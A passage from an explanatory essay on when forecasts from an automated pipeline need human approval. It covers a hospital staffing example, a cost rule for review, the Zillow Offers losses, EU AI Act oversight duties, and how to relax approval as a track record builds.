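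However, better forecasts leave people less to correct. If the hospital's pipeline already accounts for holidays, the weather and local news, the manager has fewer good reasons to change its figures. She should concentrate on events missing from the pipeline's data and leave ordinary forecasts unchanged.

Like any other reviewer, the human reviewer needs the original data. A useful screen would show her the original and cleaned counts, the pipeline's forecast, a benchmark forecast and the results of her past changes. She would have to enter her own estimate before seeing the pipeline's, then give a reason for any substantial change.

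Finally, the hospital should measure each change's "forecast value added", which is the error before the change minus the error after it. Suppose the pipeline forecasts 1,030 patients and the manager raises this to 1,250. If 1,300 arrive, the value added is 270 − 50 = 220 patients. If only 1,000 arrive, it is 30 − 250 = −220, meaning her change made the forecast worse.

A few such results are weak evidence that the reviewer improves the forecasts. If her daily changes improve the forecast by 2 patients on average, with a standard deviation of 6, the hospital needs about 70 changes to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. It should also check the forecasts she left alone, because a reviewer who changes only one forecast a year could be right each time and still fail to correct the forecast for every strike.

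## Which forecasts need human approval, and what approval should involve

An approver decides whether anyone may act on a forecast, whereas a manager who adjusts one is trying to make it more accurate. The approver doesn't have to forecast better than the pipeline to be useful, but must notice when a forecast would lead to an expensive mistake and have the power to reject it.

### The case for approval and the case against it

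A pipeline that is accurate on most days can still fail badly on one. An approver who stops that one forecast may help the hospital more than a year of small improvements to the pipeline would. The approver may also know how the hospital will use the forecast, information the pipeline usually doesn't have. A forecast of 52 admissions needs little scrutiny if it only sets next week's linen order, but much more if the hospital will close a ward because of it.

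A person also has to be answerable for the decision, because an agent can write an explanation but can't lose its job or pay compensation. If patients wait in corridors because the hospital closed the ward too soon, a regulator can ask the manager what she knew and why she went ahead.

The objections are mostly practical. Waiting for approval can make a rota forecast late, and a retailer with 100,000 products can't have a person study every forecast.

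The objection about blame is harder to answer. In the invented example, a manager who approved the forecast of 1,030 patients after seeing only the capped counts could not have known that the last four months had been at 1,300, but her name would still be on the form. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for a system they barely controlled. When a hospital asks people to sign forecasts without showing them the data, their approval adds very little safety and gives the hospital someone to blame.

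### A rule for deciding

Approval saves money when the reviewer stops a serious error. It costs money each time she reviews a forecast, and again when she overrides a sound one. The average gain per forecast is

$$G=p\,c\,L-(1-p)\,w\,W-R$$

where $p$ is the chance that a forecast contains a serious error, $c$ is the share of those errors the reviewer catches, and $L$ is the loss she prevents by catching one. She wrongly overrides a share $w$ of sound forecasts, at a cost of $W$ each, and every review costs $R$, including any delay.

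Suppose 4% of forecasts contain a serious error, and the reviewer catches 40% of these errors. Each review costs $200. The reviewer also overrides 5% of sound forecasts, and each of those overrides costs $2,000.

If an error costs $50,000, the gain is 0.04 × 0.4 × 50,000 − 0.96 × 0.05 × 2,000 − 200 = 800 − 96 − 200 = $504. If an error costs $5,000, the result is a loss of $216 (80 − 96 − 200 = −216).

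With these figures, approval breaks even when a serious error costs $18,500. The result also depends heavily on how many errors the reviewer catches. If each error costs $50,000, she has to catch about 15% of them to justify her cost. A reviewer who signs everything catches no errors and overrides no forecasts, so each approval costs $200 and has no benefit.

The rule assumes that catching an error prevents the whole loss. If the replacement forecast is also poor and prevents only half the loss, the gain in the expensive case falls from $504 to $104. A hospital should therefore have a decent replacement ready before it gives anyone the power to reject a forecast.

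These figures are all hard to know in advance. The hospital can estimate $c$ and $w$ by planting errors among real forecasts, and the finance office can roughly estimate what a bad rota costs. The chance of a serious error is the hardest to estimate, because serious errors are rare.

### Approving only some forecasts

The choice isn't limited to approving every forecast or none. Suppose automatic tests flag 10% of forecasts, and the flagged ones contain 60% of the serious errors. If the same reviewer sees only those, the results per 1,000 forecasts are:

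| | Approve every forecast | Approve flagged forecasts only |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 1,000 | 100 |
| Serious errors caught, out of 40 | 16 | 9.6 |
| Sound forecasts wrongly overridden | 48 | 3.8 |
| Net gain if an error costs $50,000 | $504,000 | $452,400 |
| Net gain if an error costs $5,000 | −$216,000 | $20,400 |

Having a person review only flagged forecasts turns a loss into a small profit when errors are cheap. When errors are expensive, it keeps about 90% of the benefit of reviewing every forecast, with a tenth of the reviews. Reviewing every forecast is still slightly better in that case, but only if fatigue doesn't make the reviewer less careful.

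### Harm that is irreversible or falls on others

The loss from an error depends on how quickly the organisation can undo what it did. Suppose a low forecast leads the hospital to close a ward, and each month without those beds costs $50,000. If the hospital notices the error and reopens the ward after a month, the loss is $50,000 and approval gains $504. If the nurses have taken other jobs and the hospital needs a year to replace them, the loss is $600,000 and approval gains about $9,300.

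Making the action easier to undo may be cheaper. The hospital could close half the beds for a month and keep the nurses on other wards, which would limit the loss even if no one spotted the error.

Expected loss is also a poor guide when an error could cause deaths or destroy the organisation, because it multiplies a very large loss by a small and very uncertain probability. It is safer to set a limit on possible losses in advance and require approval for any action that could exceed it, however reliable the pipeline seems.

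The rule also goes wrong when the organisation doesn't bear the whole loss. Suppose an error costs $50,000, of which the hospital pays $5,000 and patients bear the rest through longer waits and worse care. Approval would then lose the hospital $216 per forecast, although the hospital and patients together would gain $504. The loss in the formula should therefore include everyone's losses. An organisation has little financial reason to include other people's losses, which is one argument for making oversight a legal duty.

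Human approval isn't always worthwhile when the stakes are high. Suppose a pipeline issues flood warnings, and stopping a sound warning costs $50,000, the same as acting on a false one. With the other figures unchanged, wrong overrides cost an average of $2,400 per warning, and approval produces a net loss of $1,800 per warning. It may be better to send urgent warnings immediately and let a person cancel them afterwards.

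### Zillow's home-buying losses

The American property company Zillow lost a great deal of money on Zillow Offers, a business it began in 2018 to buy, renovate and resell homes. The business depended on forecasting what each home would sell for months later. Zillow announced on 2 November 2021 that it would close the business.

Zillow Group (2021) reported that its homes segment lost $422 million before tax in the three months to September. About $304 million of this was a write-down, because Zillow had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the following quarter, mainly on homes it had not yet finished buying.

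News reports give different totals because they use different measures. Michigan Public (2021) gives the $304 million write-down as the program's loss. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) gives more than $380 million, which matches the segment's loss before interest, depreciation and some other costs.

According to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, Zillow closed the business because it found it too hard to forecast home prices six months or more ahead and because the business needed too much capital. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices".

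Forecast error explains why Zillow could lose money on a home, but the pace of buying was a business decision. In the third quarter it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public. If a forecast is too high for the whole market, it is too high for every home in it, so the loss grows with each purchase.

Zillow had also bought more homes than it could process. The segment's revenue was about $260 million below the midpoint of the company's forecast range, which Zillow Group attributes mainly to limits on how many homes it could renovate and resell. The resulting delays probably also made the forecasting problem worse, because the longer a home waits for renovation, the further ahead the company has to forecast its price.

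Investors who sued Zillow allege, in the headings of a complaint published by the law firm Kessler Topaz, that executives decided the pricing model was setting prices too low for the company to meet its home-buying targets. Managers then allegedly added "overlays" to the model's prices under an effort called Project Ketchup. According to Midpage's case summary, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc* (2022), these overlays raised offers 4 to 8 percentage points above the algorithm's recommendations. Zillow also allegedly cut its payments to contractors, which added to the backlog because some of them then refused the work.

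A rough calculation shows how much the overlays could matter. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Zillow was offering about 7,000 homes to large investors for roughly $2.8 billion, or about $400,000 each.

Overlay on a $400,000 home: $16,000 to $32,000.
Write-down per home bought that quarter: $304 million / 9,680 = about $31,000.

If managers added overlays to every purchase that quarter, the overlays could account for half or more of the write-down, but they may have applied to far fewer homes. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. Shearman & Sterling's *Western District Of Washington Largely Declines To Dismiss Putative Class Action* explains that the court found Zillow's statements about its algorithms potentially misleading, given the alleged overlays, but the ruling only allowed the case to continue. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists a trial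 date in September 2027.

The two accounts have nearly opposite implications for human approval. If Barton is right, Zillow relied too much on forecasts of something very hard to forecast. If the investors are right, people reviewed the algorithm's prices and made them worse because they had a target to meet. A manager who has to buy more homes is a bad choice to review offers that are too low to win them.

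On either account, approving the price of each home would have missed the larger risk. Someone who had no target for buying homes should have had to approve the total number Zillow could hold at once, after seeing how much the company would lose if prices fell by 5% or 10%. The same applies to a retailer with 100,000 product forecasts that each matter little but all depend on one assumption about the Christmas season.

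### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for some AI systems, but the duty doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it in July 2026. As Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, the Act has two groups of "high-risk" systems with different dates:

| Group | Example | Duties apply from |
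|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III | Safety components in the water supply | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| Safety components of regulated products, and AI systems that are themselves such products | Some medical devices | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |

The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready, and most still aren't. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had published only one of the standards planned for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

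A listed system already on the market before December 2027 comes under the rules only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them, which could matter for a public hospital.

The current text of Article 14 of the Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to ignore or reverse the output and stop the system safely.

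This is weaker than approval, because Article 14 doesn't require a person to accept each forecast before anyone uses it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Organisations that use these systems have a separate duty under Article 26, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This includes the power to refuse. Neither article requires the overseer to see the original data or to have no stake in the result, so Zillow's alleged arrangement, in which managers had targets to meet, might have satisfied a similar rule.

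### When a forecasting system counts as high-risk

Most forecasting systems will probably fall outside the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples from energy, water, emergencies and hospitals:

| Forecast | Draft classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand, to optimise the grid | Not high-risk | Other systems handle safety |
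| Imbalances on the grid, every 15 minutes | Not high-risk | No direct link to harm |
| Sewage overflow that affects drinking water | High-risk | Safety component in the water supply |
| Spread of a wildfire, with advice on where to send crews | High-risk | Guides emergency dispatch |
| General risk of fires or floods | Not high-risk | No link to dispatch |
| Weather risks, to help commanders prepare | Exempt | People assess and confirm the priorities |
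| Patients' healing time, for managing beds | Not high-risk | Not one of the listed emergency uses |

The hospital's admissions forecast most resembles the last row, so it would probably not be high-risk. It could become high-risk if the hospital extended the pipeline to decide which patients emergency staff see first, or to assign shifts to individual nurses based on their past behaviour.

For infrastructure, the draft covers a system only if the organisation using it has been officially designated a "critical entity" under a separate EU law (McCann FitzGerald, *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, 2026). The same overflow forecast could therefore be high-risk at one water company and unregulated at another.

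Under the Commission's draft, adding a human approver doesn't make a high-risk system low-risk, because the classification depends on the system's purpose. The Commission also treats linked agents as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together, so a water company could not avoid the rules by arguing that its analysis agent only cleans data and its combination agent only calculates averages.

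Human involvement can still help to show that a system does only preparatory work, as in the example of the commanders. But the distinction is narrow, because people also make the final decisions in the wildfire example, even though the system there gives clear recommendations about where staff should go.

The grid example is also open to question. According to the draft, a bad imbalance forecast could affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but has no direct link to harm. The Digital Omnibus, published two months later, excludes systems used only for purposes such as optimising performance or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A regulator could argue that a long power cut endangers both. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission aimed to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded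 (2026).

The legal test differs from the cost rule because the Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Its list of high-risk uses doesn't include buying homes. A company could lose hundreds of millions of dollars on a forecast outside the high-risk category, so being outside it is a poor reason to skip approval.

### What the approver should see

An approver can't make a useful decision from a single number and a confident explanation. She needs enough information to notice a mistake, preferably on one screen. For the invented monthly forecast of 1,030 patients, the screen could contain:

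| Information | In the example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Original and cleaned data | Latest four months cut from 1,300 to 1,050 | A cleaning mistake |
| Benchmark forecast | 1,300, the last original value | A forecast that misses a recent change |
| Models tried and rejected | The last value ranks worst on cleaned data and best on the original | A ranking that depends on the cleaning |
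| Holdout result, scored on original data | At least 250 patients too low in each of the latest three months | A validation score that is too good |
| Disagreement | 1,030 with cleaned data, 1,183 with original data | Dependence on one decision |
| Planned action | Staffing for about 1,030 patients | What happens if the forecast is wrong |

Any of the first four rows would probably have been enough to stop this forecast, even if the approver knew nothing about exponential smoothing.

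The list of models tried should be short. If an agent tested 200, the approver needs that number, the scores of the best few, the benchmark's score and a link to the full log. The disagreement row should compare forecasts made from different data where possible.

The approver should enter her own estimate before she sees the pipeline's, as should anyone who adjusts a forecast. She can then accept the forecast, replace it with the fallback, send it back to a particular agent, or pass the decision to someone more senior.

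### Automatic triggers

A program can decide which forecasts go to the approver. A hospital might start with these triggers:

- The forecast differs from the benchmark by more than it did on 98% of past days.
- Cleaning changed several recent values in a row.
- Repeated runs of the selection agent lead to different staffing decisions.
- An input is missing or late.
- At least four of the last ten outcomes fell outside the 90% range.
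- The planned action exceeds a fixed limit, such as closing more than five beds.

A well-calibrated range should miss one outcome in ten. If misses are independent, four or more misses in ten forecasts would happen by chance only about 1.3% of the time, so the range is probably too narrow or the situation has changed.

The triggers for human approval should depend on the decision as well as the forecast itself. A small disagreement between runs might matter a lot if the forecasts fall on either side of the point where a hospital would open another ward.

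Too many triggers would undo the benefit of flagging. If six triggers each fire independently on 2% of forecasts, together they flag about 11%. Twenty would flag about a third. The hospital should drop any trigger that keeps firing without ever leading to a change.

### A fallback and a recorded reason

Like any other gate, approval needs a fallback in case the approver refuses a forecast or doesn't answer in time. Article 14 refers to a "stop" button that halts a system in a safe state. Stopping works for a company buying homes, which can stop making offers, but a hospital still has to schedule nurses, so it needs another forecast to use.

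The fallback should be the forecast whose errors do the least harm, which may not be the most accurate one. If being short of nurses costs three times as much as having too many, the hospital could staff for the higher of the benchmark and the last approved forecast. In the example, that would be 1,300 patients, which turns out to be right. If the records system had been counting patients twice, the hospital would have paid for some idle nurses for a month.

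A good fallback also makes approval cheaper by reducing the damage from a wrong override. If a wrong override costs $500 instead of $2,000, approval breaks even when a serious error costs $14,000 instead of $18,500.

If the approver doesn't answer, routine forecasts can go ahead with the fallback and a warning. Actions that are hard to reverse, such as permanently closing a ward, should wait. Silence should never count as approval, because no one could then tell whether the approver had considered the request or never opened it.

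The pipeline should record who decided, when, what was on the screen, the approver's own estimate and a short reason. A reason such as "Neighbouring emergency department closed on 3 May" is more useful than "Looks low" because someone can check it and add the closure to the data.

This record is also the best answer to the objection about blame. The approver made a mistake if she ignored original counts that were on the screen, but if the screen showed only the cleaned series, the fault lies with whoever designed it. Managers should keep this distinction in mind when they read the record. Otherwise, approvers will protect themselves by refusing anything unusual, and wrong overrides will do more harm.

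### Loosening oversight as a record builds up

A new pipeline needs more oversight than one with a long record. The hospital can reduce approval in stages:

| Stage | What people do | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | Keep using the old method and compare the pipeline's forecasts with the outcomes | The pipeline beats the benchmark on new data |
| Full approval | Decide on every forecast before use | Enough forecasts without a serious error |
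| Approval by trigger | Decide on flagged forecasts and a small random sample of the others | The sample contains few errors that the triggers missed |
| Checks afterwards | Approve only actions above the fixed limit, and check a weekly sample of other forecasts after use | No further stage |

The decision rule gives a rough idea of how long full approval should last. Approval of every forecast is worthwhile as long as the chance of a serious error is above

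$$p^*=\frac{R+wW}{cL+wW}$$

The formula comes from setting the gain to zero and solving for $p$. If $n$ independent forecasts contain no serious error, the hospital can be 95% confident that the chance of one is below roughly $3/n$. It therefore needs about $3/p^*$ forecasts without a serious error before it can stop approving them all. The other figures here are the same as before:

| Cost of a serious error | Approval is worthwhile above | Forecasts needed without a serious error |
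|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 14% | About 20 |
| $50,000 | 1.5% | About 200 |
| $500,000 | 0.15% | About 2,000 |
| $5,000,000 | 0.015% | About 20,000 |

A hospital that makes one forecast a day could collect 200 in less than seven months, but 20,000 would take about 55 years. For decisions where an error would do the most harm, a good record alone can never be long enough to justify dropping approval. Monthly forecasts have the same problem even at much lower stakes, because collecting 200 would take nearly 17 years.

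The hospital has to define a serious error before it starts counting, for example as any forecast that is off by more than 15 patients. It should also count errors that the approver caught, since they would have done harm if she had missed them. The figures are also reliable only if the future resembles the past. Two hundred quiet summer days are weak evidence about a flu epidemic, so the record should include at least one difficult winter.

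Oversight should also tighten again when something changes. If the hospital switches to a new language model, the old model's record no longer applies in full, even if the new model is better on average. The hospital can test the new model on stored past cases, despite the risk of leakage, and then return to full approval for a while. A new data source, a serious error or a new use for the forecast should also lead to tighter oversight. For example, a forecast that has been reliable for ordering linen for three years hasn't been tested as a basis for closing a ward.
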